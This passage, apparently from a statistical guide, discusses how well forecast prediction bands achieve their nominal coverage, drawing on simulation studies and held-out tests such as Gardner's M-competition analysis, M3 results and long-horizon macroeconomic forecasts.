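| 20 | 1.36 | 2.14 | 93% |
| 50 | 1.31 | 2.03 | 94% |

A forecaster who assumes no bias and uses the RMSE needs a slightly smaller multiplier, 2.23 instead of 2.37 for ten errors. These multipliers give the right coverage on average over many possible records. With only ten errors, s is typically off by about 24%, so any one band may be much too wide or too narrow.

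Chatfield thinks that the t distribution makes little difference above about 20 observations and that below 20 the choice of model is likely to matter more. But the correction is easy to apply, and at n = 5 it is large.

The independence assumption often fails at long horizons. Year-ahead forecasts made a month apart share eleven months of surprises, so twenty consecutive errors contain far less information than twenty independent ones.

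### How σ grows with the horizon

Many forecasters estimate σ, the standard deviation of the one-step forecast error, and multiply it by √h for a forecast h steps ahead, as in the Dow Jones example. This is correct when the series is a random walk and the forecast is its latest value, because the error is then the sum of h independent steps, whose variances add up to hσ². Chatfield warns that the rule can be seriously wrong in other cases.

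Exponential smoothing is a common alternative, in which each new forecast moves a fraction α of the way from the old forecast towards the latest outcome. Its errors have a standard deviation of

σ_h = σ√[1 + (h − 1)α²]

At α = 1, this formula reduces to the random walk's √h rule. At α = 0.3 and twelve months ahead, the formula gives 1.41σ and the √h rule gives 3.46σ, so using the √h rule would make the band about 2.5 times too wide.

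The Federal Reserve's errors grow with the forecast horizon at different rates for different series. Going from one year ahead to three, the √h rule multiplies the RMSE by √3. For the Treasury bill rate this gives 2.42, against an actual 2.41. The rule's estimate is too high for GDP growth (3.03 against 2.19) and inflation (1.70 against 1.02), and too low for unemployment (1.39 against 1.90). The three-year figures come from a single forecaster, the US administration, so the close match for interest rates may be partly luck.

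Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the calculation of safety stocks when demand is forecasted*, criticise the practice of finding the variance of a total by multiplying the one-period variance by the number of periods before a delivery arrives. If the company has misjudged average sales, the same mistake affects every month, so the forecast errors are correlated even when sales are not. Suppose the company estimates the average from ten months of sales with σ = 4 and forecasts the total for the next six. Multiplying the one-month forecast variance by six gives a standard deviation of 10.3 units, but the true figure is √(6 × 16 + 36 × 16/10), or 12.4. A nominal 95% band based on the smaller figure covers about 90%.

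*Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing* (Boyd and Tomé, 2026) compared different growth rates on 340 series of radiation doses to patients' organs. Bands for the total remaining dose covered too little when they assumed a fixed average dose, and the shortfall grew with the horizon. Bands based on α of 0.4 or more generally covered too much.

A more direct approach is to measure a separate σ_h from past errors at each horizon, but long horizons leave few errors. In *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* (2025), the test period provides 20 errors one year ahead and 2 errors nineteen years ahead. With two errors, the small-sample multiplier for a 95% band is 15.6.

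The estimate of σ_h can also be larger at a shorter horizon than at the next longer one. Reifschneider and Tulip found that forecasts of current-year inflation made in the third quarter had a larger RMSE than those made in the second, 0.80 against 0.75, although they had less of the year left to predict. They attribute this to chance. Chatfield suggests averaging σ_h over adjacent horizons, which here would give both quarters about 0.78. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2022) uses regressions with constraints suited to forecasts of a fixed event, such as GDP growth in a given year, which get easier as the event approaches.

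### How far back to look

A longer record gives a more reliable estimate of σ, provided the size of the errors hasn't changed. With n independent normal errors, the estimate is typically off by about 1/√(2n) of σ, which is 16% for 20 errors and 11% for 40.

Suppose the company has 40 monthly errors, and the latest 20 come from a period with σ = 4. If σ was 4.4 in the earlier period, using all 40 gives about 4.2, which is 5% too high, and the steadier estimate is worth that small bias. If σ was 6 earlier, using all 40 gives 5.1, which is 27% too high, and the company should drop the older errors. But the company would have to estimate the change in σ from the same noisy records.

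The Federal Reserve uses a moving 20-year window as a compromise. Reifschneider and Tulip found that errors were substantially larger in the 1996–2015 window than in the 1988–2007 window, especially for growth and unemployment, because the later window includes the financial crisis. Using the later window amounts to assuming one such crisis every twenty years. The window for the 2025 projections, 2005 to 2024, includes both the crisis and the pandemic. When 2008 and 2009 drop out, around 2030, the bands may narrow even if forecasting has not improved.

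Adding more forecasters improves the estimate of σ only slightly. The Federal Reserve averages the RMSEs of up to six sources, but their errors have correlations of roughly 0.85 to 0.98. At a correlation of 0.9, twenty years of errors from six forecasters give an estimate of σ about as precise as 24 years from one.

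## What do simulated paths show?

A forecaster who estimates σ from one record can't see how the band would have turned out with a different record. On a computer, the forecaster can generate thousands of records from a known process and count how often the resulting bands contain what comes next. To test an 80% band for its sales, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a process. For example, each month's gap from average sales of 100 is 0.85 times the previous month's gap, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 4.
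2. Generate a history, say 120 months.
3. Build the band from that history alone.
4. Generate many futures, say 1,000, by running the process on from the last month of the history.
5. Count the share of futures inside the band at each horizon.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with many new histories, and average the results.

In step 3 the forecaster has to ignore the true process and its σ, because real forecasters don't know them. The futures in step 4 must start where the history ended, because the forecast does too. With 1,000 futures, chance moves the share inside an 80% band by only about 1.3 points, but coverage can differ much more from one history to the next, which is why step 6 is needed. The result is the coverage on each date separately. The chance that a path stays inside the band on every date is lower.

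### Where simulated futures come from

Forecasters also build bands from simulated futures, for instance by taking the range that holds the middle 80% of them. They don't know the true process, so they have to simulate the futures from an estimate of it.

One method is to fit a model and draw the shocks from an assumed distribution, usually a normal one. Another is to resample, drawing each shock at random from past errors and putting it back. If the company's past errors include a few large positive ones, resampled futures will include them too, and the band will reach further up than down. But no resampled shock can be larger than the largest on record. With 100 past errors, the next one has about a 1 in 100 chance of being larger than all of them, so resampling is a poor guide to a 99% band one step ahead.

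Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, set out a version that also allows for uncertainty about the model's coefficients. ARIMA models forecast a series from its own past values and shocks. The steps are:

1. Fit the model and collect its residuals, scaled up slightly because residuals are usually too small.
2. Generate an artificial history from the fitted model and resampled residuals, and refit the model to it. The coefficients come out a little different.
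3. Using the new coefficients and fresh residuals, generate one future from the last real observations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and take the band from the resulting futures.

In simulations with normal, skewed and outlier-prone errors, this method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but refitting takes a lot of computing. In *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019) left refitting out because it improved performance only slightly.

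Resampling doesn't protect against a wrong model, because the model still determines how shocks carry forward. *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series* (2025) shows this for count data, although its intervals are for the probability of an outcome rather than the outcome itself. Coverage was good when the artificial histories came from the right model and systematically too low when they came from a wrong one.

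### The right model, with 120 observations

Lee and Scholtes applied the six-step procedure to three processes, using 1,000 histories of 120 observations and 1,000 futures for each. In the first process, each value is 0.85 times the previous one plus a shock with a standard deviation of 1. The second depends on the last three values, and the third on the last value and the last shock.

They collected past errors much as Williams and Goodman did, but fitted the forecasting model to only the latest 30 observations each time. This gave 90 errors one step ahead and 81 ten steps ahead. They compared several 80% bands. The first uses k = 1.28 and the σ_h implied by the fitted model's formula. The second also uses k = 1.28, but takes σ_h from the past errors and shifts the band by their mean. The third has no multiplier and runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past errors.

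The table gives average coverage for the first process when the forecaster has picked the right type of model.

| Shocks | Steps ahead | Model formula | Standard deviation of past errors | Percentiles of past errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| Normal | 10 | 74% | 74% | 73% |
| Exponential | 1 | 89% | 87% | 78% |
| Exponential | 10 | 76% | 76% | 73% |
| Two clusters | 1 | 90% | 88% | 77% |
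| Two clusters | 10 | 77% | 77% | 74% |

With normal shocks, the only problem is that the forecaster has to estimate everything from 120 observations. This lowers coverage by about one point at one step and six at ten. At ten steps the past errors overlap, and the 90 observations after the first window contain only nine separate ten-step stretches. In the other two processes shocks fade faster, and the second band covered 78% and 77% at ten steps.

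Exponential shocks raise one-step coverage to 87%, close to the 90% expected for this shape at k = 1.28 when σ is known, so the band is wider than it needs to be. The excess coverage is gone by ten steps because the error is then a sum of ten shocks, which is much less skewed than a single shock. Only the shortfall from the small sample remains.

The two-cluster shocks are an extreme case. Before rescaling, nine in ten come from a cluster around −1 and one in ten from a cluster around +9, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1. The overall σ is √10 (about 3.2), so a band at k = 1.28 reaches about 4 units either way. It contains nearly all of the first cluster and none of the second. Raising k from 1.3 to 2 widens the band by about half but raises coverage only from 89.9% to 90.0%, because almost no errors fall between the clusters.

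### Coverage varies from history to history

An average coverage of 74% could mean that every band covers about 74%, or that some cover 95% and others 50%. Lee and Scholtes report a standard error for each average, and multiplying it by √1,000 gives the standard deviation between histories. For normal shocks at ten steps, both types of band average 74%, but the standard deviation is about 16 points for the band based on past errors and 7 for the formula band, so the formula band's coverage is much steadier when the model is right.

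Variation in a band's width lowers average coverage, even when the average width stays the same. Suppose half of all histories lead to a band of ±1σ and half to a band of ±3σ. If errors are normal, average coverage is (68.3 + 99.7)/2, or 84%. A band that is always ±2σ has the same average width and covers 95%. Widening the band from ±2σ to ±3σ adds less coverage than narrowing it to ±1σ removes, because coverage rises more slowly as k grows.

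This could help explain an odd result in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025). On simulated series of 100 and 200 observations, its regression-based methods gave wider bands but somewhat lower coverage than the other methods. The paper leaves the pattern for further investigation.

### The wrong model

Lee and Scholtes also deliberately fitted the wrong model, keeping the shocks normal so that only the model would be wrong. They first checked how easily a forecaster could make such mistakes. A standard selection rule picked the right number of past values in 72% of histories for the first process and 53% for the second. A standard test failed to distinguish the first process from a random walk about 70% of the time.

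In the table, "past errors" means the band based on their mean and standard deviation.

| True process | Forecast from | Formula, 1 step | Past errors, 1 step | Formula, 10 steps | Past errors, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on last value | Last three values | 78% | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| Depends on last three values | Last value | 78% | 79% | 78% | 78% |
| Depends on last value | Random walk | 80% | 80% | 92% | 77% |
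| Random walk | Model that returns to an average | 78% | 79% | 67% | 73% |
| Depends on last value and last shock | Moving average | 78% | 84% | 74% | 76% |
| Depends on last value and last shock | Exponential smoothing | 79% | 80% | 89% | 79% |
| Depends on last value | Right model, plus a bias of 1 | 59% | 79% | 69% | 75% |

Using the wrong number of past values has little effect on the forecast bands, but mistaking a series that returns to its average for one that wanders freely, or the reverse, has a large effect ten steps ahead.

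You can check the 92% in the third row by hand. For this process, a no-change forecast has one-step errors with a standard deviation of 1.04, so the random-walk rule gives 1.04 × √10, or 3.29, at ten steps. The process pulls values back towards their average, so the actual standard deviation at ten steps is only 2.41. At k = 1.28 the band therefore extends 1.75 actual standard deviations either side of the forecast, which covers 92% of normal errors.

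In the fourth row, the fitted model forecasts a return to the average that does not happen. Its σ_h levels off while the real errors keep growing, and coverage falls to 67%. The band based on past errors covers 73%, still well short of 80%.

The biased forecast in the last row misses by one standard deviation on average. This puts the upper and lower edges of the band 0.28 and 2.28 standard deviations from the centre of the outcomes, so coverage should be about 60%, and the simulation gave 59%. Shifting the band by the mean past error restores coverage to 79%. The formula band covers more outcomes at ten steps because σ_h is nearly twice as large and the bias is the same size.

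Lee and Scholtes also varied the length of the history. With a wrong model, longer histories brought the bands based on past errors closer to 80% coverage but did not improve the formula bands. They recommend at least 120 observations for forecasts up to ten steps ahead.

They also tried a band that uses no forecast and runs between percentiles of the series' past values. For the random walk, it covered only 58% of outcomes one step ahead, because it is centred on where the series used to be.

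### Testing a band on its own simulator

Suppose the company models sales as a random walk with a monthly σ of 4. It simulates 10,000 values for next month, finds that ±7.8 units contains 95% of them, and checks this band on 10,000 new simulated values. The band will contain 95% of the new values, give or take about 0.2 points. If the real σ has risen to 6, the band will contain only 81% of actual outcomes. The simulation can't reveal this because it still uses a σ of 4, so the check only tests whether the company calculated the band correctly.

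Simulating a million more values would bring the figure even closer to 95%. Checking the band on new random numbers is still good practice, because otherwise it could look good just by fitting quirks of the first batch. But both batches contain the same mistake about σ.

Resampled futures have the same problem. If the company sizes a band on resampled past errors and then tests it on more draws from those same errors, the measured coverage will match the target even if next year's errors are twice as large.

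Lee and Scholtes avoided this by keeping the process that generated the futures separate from the method that built the band. A forecaster can get the same separation by building the band from simulated paths and testing it on real outcomes. *Simulation-Augmented Multi-Step Split Conformal Prediction for Aggregated Forecasts* (2026) did this for annual totals, using 10,000 simulated paths of each monthly series. On real data, including a company's own sales, its bands were wider and covered more outcomes than a simpler method's, but both methods missed the target coverage.

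### Recent simulations of coverage and width

Most of the figures above are for coverage only. More recent studies also report width, which shows how a method reached its coverage.

The largest simulation study is *Foundation or Formula*, by Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026). They generated 7,200 series from nine processes, with histories of 24 to 200 observations, and forecast 12 steps ahead with 80% bands. They compared software that automatically selects an ARIMA or exponential smoothing model with TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google trained in advance on many other series.

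| Process | Automatic ARIMA | Automatic exponential smoothing | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend with random drift | 70.6% | 61.8% | 70.4% |
| Seasonal pattern that changes slowly | 72.4% | 68.6% | 81.8% |
| Calm and turbulent periods | 76.0% | 82.5% | 80.7% |
| Sudden jump in level | 98.6% | 98.7% | 85.9% |
| Average of all nine processes | 79.4% | 79.0% | 81.4% |

All three averages are close to 80%, but the individual processes range from 62% to 99%. Without the jump process, the ARIMA average would fall to 77.0%. The averages therefore depend on the choice to include one jump process among nine, and simulation can't show how common jumps are in practice.

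The jump came 70% of the way through the history and was ten times the standard deviation of the noise. It raises coverage by inflating the estimated σ. Suppose the company's monthly sales changes have a σ of 4, and one change in 100 is a jump of 40 units. The average squared change rises from about 16 to about 32, so the estimated σ rises to 5.7 and every band becomes 40% wider, even though sales have settled down again. In the simulation, the classical methods had scaled widths of 4.8 to 10.4 for this process, compared with 3.0 to 5.1 for TimesFM-3.

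A jump after the history has the opposite effect. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, tested 90% bands based on percentiles of past errors. They used 300 observations to fit the model, 300 to collect errors and 300 to test, and repeated this 50 times for each process. Fixed bands covered about 90% when the process stayed the same. When the mean rose by one standard deviation at the start of the test period, coverage fell to about 84%.

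Basing the band on only the latest 50 errors lowered coverage to 81%, because those errors also came from before the jump. Methods that kept updating the band during the test period restored coverage to about 90%. One of these, which fit 25 models to resampled data, gave the widest bands on the three stable processes but no better coverage than the simpler methods.

*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) compares methods that update the band after each outcome. On one simulated series, a band with an average width of 0.350 covered 89.5% of outcomes, and one with an average width of 0.363 covered 90.9%. The second band was 3.7% wider, roughly in line with the 4.3% or so that raising k would require for the same gain in coverage if errors were normal. But the individual updating rules all covered between 90.1% and 90.9% and differed considerably in width, so some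 were much wider than they needed to be.

### Simulated series and real ones

Ebrahim and colleagues also ran their methods on 1,000 real monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. TimesFM-3's coverage fell from 81% on the simulated series to 76%, while automatic ARIMA's hardly changed, at 78%. An earlier version of TimesFM covered 81% on both. The M4 forecasts ran 18 steps ahead instead of 12, which may account for a little of TimesFM-3's drop.

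They note that simulated series leave out measurement errors, calendar effects and changes in how a series behaves. They also measured how closely their simulated series resembled the real ones in trend, seasonality and predictability. With fixed settings for each process, just under half of the M4 series had a close simulated match. Drawing the settings at random from wide ranges raised this to about three-quarters.

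Simulated series that closely matched a real one were of little use for choosing a method. The researchers used the ten most similar simulated series to predict how accurate TimesFM-3's central forecasts would be on each real series relative to automatic ARIMA's. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.06.

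## What happens when bands are tested on held-out data?

Simulations show what a jump or a wrong model does to a band, but not how often real series jump or how wrong real models are. A forecaster can find that out by building a band from the early part of a real record and counting how many later outcomes fall inside it.

### Single splits and rolling origins

The simplest test is a single split. A company with 120 months of sales figures could fit its model and measure σ on the first 108 months, forecast the last 12, and count how many outcomes fall inside the band. This requires fitting the model only once, but all 12 forecasts start from the same month. If sales jump after two months, the remaining ten outcomes may all fall outside the band. A different starting month might give a very different result.

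A rolling-origin test starts from many dates, known as origins:

1. Fit the model and set the band using only months 1 to 60.
2. Forecast the next 12 months and record which outcomes fall inside the band.
3. Add month 61 to the data, refit the model and reset the band.
4. Forecast again, and continue to the end of the record.

This gives the company 60 outcomes one month ahead and 49 outcomes twelve months ahead, compared with one of each from the single split. Some forecasters keep all the old data at each step. Others drop the oldest month whenever they add a new one, which picks up changes in σ faster but leaves fewer errors to estimate it from. Williams and Goodman moved the origin in the same way but used the errors to set a band, so that band has to be tested on later outcomes.

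Both tests give misleading results if information from the held-out period leaks into the band. The crudest leak is measuring σ on the test outcomes themselves. In the earlier example where σ rises from 4 to 6, a 95% band set beforehand covers only 81% of outcomes. If the company calculates σ from the new errors, it will find coverage of about 95%, but it could not have drawn that band in advance.

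Choosing a model by its test results is a less obvious way to leak test data. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, compared official US energy projections with a straight line fitted to recent data. They tried fitting the line to 5 to 10 years of data and chose 7 because it worked best in the test period. The line beat the official projections for 8 of 18 quantities, but a forecaster at the start of the test period couldn't have known to choose 7 years. A forecaster who tries several values of k on held-out data and reports only the best one makes the same mistake.

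Rolling-origin tests can also leak future data through the forecast horizon. A band set in month 60 can use 12-month errors only from forecasts made in month 48 or earlier, because later ones have not yet come due. A test can easily include errors from the next twelve months' forecasts by accident. Data revisions cause a milder leak, because statistical agencies revise economic figures for years and a test on today's figures uses better data than forecasters had at the time.

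### Gardner's test of 1,001 series

Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, tested four multipliers on 1,001 series from the M-competition, a public contest of forecasting methods. He split each series once, holding out the last 6 years of annual data, 8 quarters of quarterly data or 18 months of monthly data.

He forecast using exponential smoothing with a damped trend, which flattens out as the forecast reaches further ahead. To get σ_h, he measured the model's errors one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on, over the same data he had used for fitting, without refitting. He multiplied each σ_h by 1.645 and 1.96, the normal multipliers for 90% and 95% coverage, and by 3.16 and 4.47, the Chebyshev multipliers for the same targets.

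| k | Coverage if errors are normal and σ is right | Held-out coverage | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 90.0% | 72.7% | 1.50 |
| 1.96 | 95.0% | 78.2% | 1.59 |
| 3.16 | 99.8% | 91.8% | 1.82 |
| 4.47 | 99.999% | 96.4% | 2.13 |

The last column gives the ratio r of true spread to estimated σ that would produce the held-out coverage if errors were normal. In the first row, coverage is 72.7%, which is the share of normal errors that fall within 1.10 standard deviations. The band extends to 1.645 of Gardner's estimated standard deviations, so r is 1.645/1.10, or about 1.5.

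If the only problem were that σ was too small, r would be the same in every row. An r of 1.5 fits the first row, but with that value 0.3% of outcomes should miss the widest band, and 3.6% did. No single correction to σ can make these results fit normal errors.

At least two other explanations fit. The errors may be normally distributed, with σ much less accurate for some series than for others. If σ were right for half of the series and 2.3 times too small for the rest, the four bands would cover 71%, 78%, 91% and 97%. Or the errors may have fat tails in every series. If they followed the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and σ were 2.13 times too small for every series, the bands would cover 73%, 79%, 92% and 96%.

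Gardner's totals fit either explanation, but the remedies differ. If only some series have a bad σ, the forecaster should try to identify them, because the others need a multiplier of only 1.96 for 95% coverage. If the errors are fat-tailed, every band needs to be wider, with a multiplier of about 2.9 for 90% coverage and 3.9 for 95%.

In either case, larger multipliers added more coverage than they would under the normal curve. Raising k from 1.96 to 3.16 added 13.6 percentage points of coverage, compared with 4.8 for normal errors with the right σ. Raising it again to 4.47 added 4.6 points, compared with 0.2.

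Coverage also changed with the horizon, even though Gardner had measured σ separately for each horizon. At k = 1.645, it fell from 80% one step ahead to 66% six steps ahead, then rose to 72% at seven steps. It probably rose because the annual series, which had the worst coverage, have only six held-out outcomes and so drop out after the sixth step.

Many of the annual series were very short. Gardner broke down the results by length for a sample of 111 series.

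| Fitted observations | Series | k = 1.645 | k = 1.96 | k = 3.16 | k = 4.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 17 | 51.8% | 57.3% | 71.8% | 82.7% |
| 20–29 | 6 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 30–39 | 16 | 74.5% | 81.4% | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| 40–49 | 13 | 67.2% | 76.0% | 93.6% | 98.5% |
| 50–59 | 16 | 74.5% | 80.1% | 89.8% | 95.8% |
| 60 or more | 43 | 74.9% | 79.8% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

For series with fewer than 20 observations, the implied r is 2.3 at the smallest multiplier and 3.3 at the largest. Estimating coefficients from so little data explains only part of these values, since the regression formula gives an r of about 1.4 for 15 observations and 5 coefficients.

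Above 20 observations, coverage hardly depends on the length of the record. Even with 60 or more observations, the normal 95% band covered only 80% of held-out values. Errors caused by small samples should shrink as the record grows, so the remaining shortfall probably comes from models that were wrong or series that changed. Gardner called the Chebyshev bands "highly reliable" from 20 observations up, although the 20–29 group contains only six series and 40 forecasts.

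### Why the Chebyshev bands came out right

The two Chebyshev bands covered 91.8% and 96.4% of outcomes, close to their targets of 90% and 95%. This closeness is not a success for the inequality, because the targets are minimums that actual coverage should normally far exceed. With the right σ, k = 3.16 covers 99.8% of normal errors and 98.8% of errors from the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

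The match came from two mistakes that roughly cancelled. If the fat-tailed explanation is right, σ was about 2.1 times too small. With the right σ, a 90% band would need a multiplier of 1.36, so Chebyshev's 3.16 is about 2.3 times too large, and at 95% the multiplier is 2.4 times too large. The bands were therefore only slightly too wide.

Gardner gives a similar explanation, that the errors weren't normal and were larger after the fitting period than within it, often because a trend changed direction. In one quarterly series, he fitted the model to 56 quarters and forecast the next eight, during which the trend changed drastically. All eight outcomes were inside the Chebyshev band, but only three were inside the normal one.

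Wide Chebyshev multipliers can offset a σ that is too small, but the two errors would not cancel with a different σ. A company that measures σ on out-of-sample errors and then applies Chebyshev multipliers would probably get a nominal 90% band that covers 98% or more of outcomes. For the 20 annual series in Gardner's sample, however, the 90% Chebyshev band covered only 78%. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees at least 90% coverage whatever the shape of the distribution, but only if σ is not underestimated. Gardner warns that the approach may not perform as well on other data.

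Chatfield thinks 95% bands widened in this way may be of "little practical use" except to show how uncertain the future is. They are more than twice as wide as normal bands, which is a real drawback, but the normal bands missed more than four times as often as planned in Gardner's data.

Chatfield also reports Granger's suggestion to publish 50% bands, which are less sensitive to outliers and wrong assumptions. Chatfield finds them undesirable because the outcome has only an even chance of falling inside. They would not have fixed calibration in Gardner's data. Under both explanations above, σ is too small, which shrinks every band, so a nominal 50% band would have covered only about 37% of outcomes.

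### The M3 competition

A statistics blogger at freerangestats.info fitted two automatic methods to each of the 3,003 series from the M3 competition, held in 2000, and counted how many later outcomes fell inside each method's bands. He also tried a combined band, which runs from the lower of the two lower edges to the higher of the two upper edges.

| Method | 80% band | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 75% | 90% |
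| ARIMA | 74% | 88% |
| Combined band | 83% | 94% |

The first two rows imply an r of 1.1 at the 80% level and 1.2 to 1.3 at the 95% level. These results are much better than in Gardner's test, though r again rises with the nominal level. The two contests used different series, and here σ came from the models' formulas, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

The combined band's coverage was slightly too high at the 80% level and slightly too low at the 95% level. Fat tails would produce this pattern, because they make a band that is wide enough at one level the wrong width at the other. Resampling past errors instead of using formulas lowered coverage by two to four percentage points for all three methods.

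In a few series, no outcomes fell inside the band. This suggests that σ is badly wrong for some series and adequate for others, although outcomes forecast from the same origin tend to miss the band together anyway.

The blog also reports that coverage was higher for longer forecast periods, and suggests that as bands widen, random variation matters more than having the wrong model. But this compares different series, and those with the longest forecast periods are monthly, which also tend to have the longest records, so the longer forecast period may not be the cause.

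### Do past errors predict later ones?

The competition bands mostly relied on how well a model fit its own data. Other tests have used errors from earlier forecasts, which avoids the problem with fitted errors but still assumes that the next period will resemble the last.

The US Energy Information Administration publishes long-range projections of energy prices, production and use, with alternative scenarios but no bands. Kaack and colleagues found that the range between the highest and lowest scenarios contained only 14% of actual values, on average, two to nine years ahead. The agency doesn't design the scenarios to have any particular coverage. Each one typically changes one or a few assumptions, so the range leaves out most cases in which many assumptions are wrong at once.

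Kaack and colleagues used the record up to 2002 to build four kinds of band-like forecast, each a full distribution of outcomes, and tested them on projections published from 2003 to 2014. Two used normal distributions centred on the official projection, with σ_h taken either from past forecast errors or from past changes in the quantity itself. The other two used the recorded errors directly, one with their median removed and one without. They scored each method on how tightly its distribution was concentrated around the actual value.

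The normal distribution based on past forecast errors scored best for 9 of the 18 quantities and beat the scenarios for all 18. The distribution of recorded errors with its median kept scored best for only two. Keeping the median shifts the forecast to correct for past bias, and that bias usually did not continue. This supports a symmetric band of ±kσ around the unshifted forecast. But each quantity had only 5 to 11 test outcomes per horizon, and the score ranks the methods but doesn't measure whether any of them is calibrated.

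The σ values also show how wide such bands have to be. For electricity sales, σ was 1.5% one year ahead and 7.6% nine years ahead. For natural gas prices nine years ahead, it was 0.76 on a logarithmic scale, so a band at k = 1 runs from the forecast divided by 2.1 to the forecast times 2.1. For a forecast of $4, that band would run from about $1.90 to $8.60, and at k = 1.96 it would run from about $0.90 to $17.80. Working in logarithms keeps the lower edge above zero and puts more of the width above the forecast.

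In *Empirical Prediction Intervals for County Population Forecasts*, Rayer, Smith and Tayman (2009) used simple trend methods to forecast the populations of 2,482 US counties from census figures between 1900 and 2000. For each census, they set a 90% band wide enough to contain 90% of the percentage errors in an earlier set of forecasts. The method doesn't use σ or k, or assume a shape for the error distribution.

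For ten-year forecasts, the bands covered 90.8% on average, but coverage ranged from 80% to 98.5%. Both extremes arose because each band was based on the previous decade's errors. The band for 1980 used the errors from 1970 and reached 21% either side, when it needed to reach 26%. The band for 1990 used the large errors from 1980 and reached 26%, when 16% would have been enough. If the counties' errors were independent, chance would move coverage by only about 0.6 points from one census to the next, so the errors of thousands of counties were evidently correlated.

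Coverage also varied with counties' past growth, even though Rayer and colleagues set separate bands for each growth group. In the ten-year forecasts, it averaged 84% for counties whose populations had been shrinking by more than 10% a decade and 93% for those that had been growing by more than 25%. Population size made little difference.

The 75% bands had about the right coverage on average, but their coverage varied more between censuses because more errors lie near the edge of a narrower band. If errors are normal and the true σ is 10% larger than the estimate, coverage falls by 4.6 points for a 75% band and 3.5 points for a 90% band.

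Average coverage was also about 91% for forecasts 20 and 30 years ahead, but these tests used data from after the forecasts began. Rayer and colleagues say they used errors from forecasts that had already come due when each new forecast began, but their coverage figures match errors from the census just before the target year. For example, the band for 20-year forecasts of the 1990 population used errors from 1980, ten years after the forecasts began.

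Using only the errors known at the time would have changed the results considerably. For 30-year forecasts, such bands can be calculated for only three censuses, and all three would have been too wide. The 1980 band would have extended 79% either side of the forecast, when 49% was enough. The large errors of the Depression and wartime decades would have kept the bands wide long after forecasting became easier.

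### Averages over 10 to 50 years

At very long horizons, the band depends heavily on whether the model assumes that a series returns to its average. Lunsford and West tested this on 136 annual series from up to 18 countries, most about 150 years long (*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2024). They forecast the average value over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, starting from 48 years of data and moving the forecast origin forward one year at a time.

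Their bands had nominal coverage of 68%, which corresponds to k ≈ 1 for the three simple models in the table. The first model treats each year as an independent draw around a constant average. The second assumes gaps from the average fade over time, and the third is a random walk. The table shows median coverage across series, with the typical width in brackets as a multiple of the first model's width.

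| Series | Years averaged | Constant average | Fading gaps | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, such as GDP growth | 10 | 50% (1) | 70% (1.4) | 95% (6.6) |
| | 25 | 42% (1) | 66% (1.5) | 98% (14) |
| | 50 | 27% (1) | 54% (1.6) | 100% (24) |
| Persistent, such as interest rates | 10 | 13% (1) | 55% (2.2) | 70% (2.9) |
| | 25 | 9% (1) | 40% (3.7) | 72% (6.5) |
| | 50 | 4% (1) | 31% (5.3) | 78% (12) |

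Adjusting k could not make up for using the wrong model here. The constant-average model's bands for interest rates missed almost all outcomes, while the random walk's bands for GDP growth were several times too wide. Lunsford and West judge the fading-gaps model reasonably well calibrated for stable series at 10 and 25 years, and the random walk for persistent ones. They found no model well calibrated at 50 years.

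The test uses information that forecasters wouldn't normally have. Lunsford and West sorted the series into stable and persistent ones using estimates from the whole test, whereas a forecaster in 1919 would have had to guess. They also used the latest revised data. A more complex model that they tried doesn't require sorting the series, but at ten years its bands covered 73% of outcomes for stable series and only 56% for persistent ones.

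Overlap between forecasts is a bigger limitation. For GDP growth, each country has 93 forecasts of ten-year averages, but they cover at most ten separate decades. The 53 forecasts of 50-year averages cover only two separate periods. At that horizon, the fading-gaps model's coverage for the middle half of stable series ranged from 28% to 80%, so the 54% median is very rough.

### Bands that were too wide

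The most common result in these tests is a band that is too narrow, because σ or the model was fitted to past data. The ratio of actual to planned misses also grows with the nominal level. In the M3 test, ARIMA bands missed 1.3 times as often as planned at 80% and 2.4 times as often at 95%. Gardner's normal bands missed 2.7 times as often as planned at 90% and 4.4 times as often at 95%. Multipliers from the normal table are therefore likely to be least reliable when forecasters want high coverage.

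Residual-based bands sometimes come close to their target coverage. *Forecasting crude oil futures price with energy uncertainty* set 95% bands around machine-learning forecasts by resampling errors from the training data. The bands covered about 94.5% of test outcomes one month ahead and 92.6% three months ahead. *A robust multi-location evaluation of a machine learning framework for wind power* reports 93% coverage for a 95% band based on the standard deviation of validation errors. That figure is a fair test only if coverage was measured on different outcomes from those used to calculate σ.

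Some bands were too wide. *Forecasting the daily demand for emergency medical ambulances in England and Wales* tested forecasts from 7 to 84 days ahead, and its 80% and 95% bands covered 84.7% and 96.5% of outcomes. Coverage barely changed with the horizon. If errors were normal, the 80% band could have been about 10% narrower and the 95% band about 7% narrower while still reaching their target coverage.

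The excess was much larger in *Portability of short term wind power forecasting*. At the Kelmarsh wind farm, two neural-network methods produced 95% bands for output six hours ahead. The bands averaged 47% and 50% of the range of output in width, and both methods covered 100% of outcomes. This coverage shows that the bands were too wide, but not by how much, because a band that just reaches the largest error and one twice as wide both cover 100% of outcomes.

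## How many outcomes does it take to judge a band?

A calibrated 90% band usually won't contain exactly 90 of the next 100 outcomes, just as a fair coin rarely lands heads exactly 50 times in 100. If every outcome has the same chance, p, of falling inside the band, and the outcomes are independent, the measured coverage over n outcomes has a standard error of

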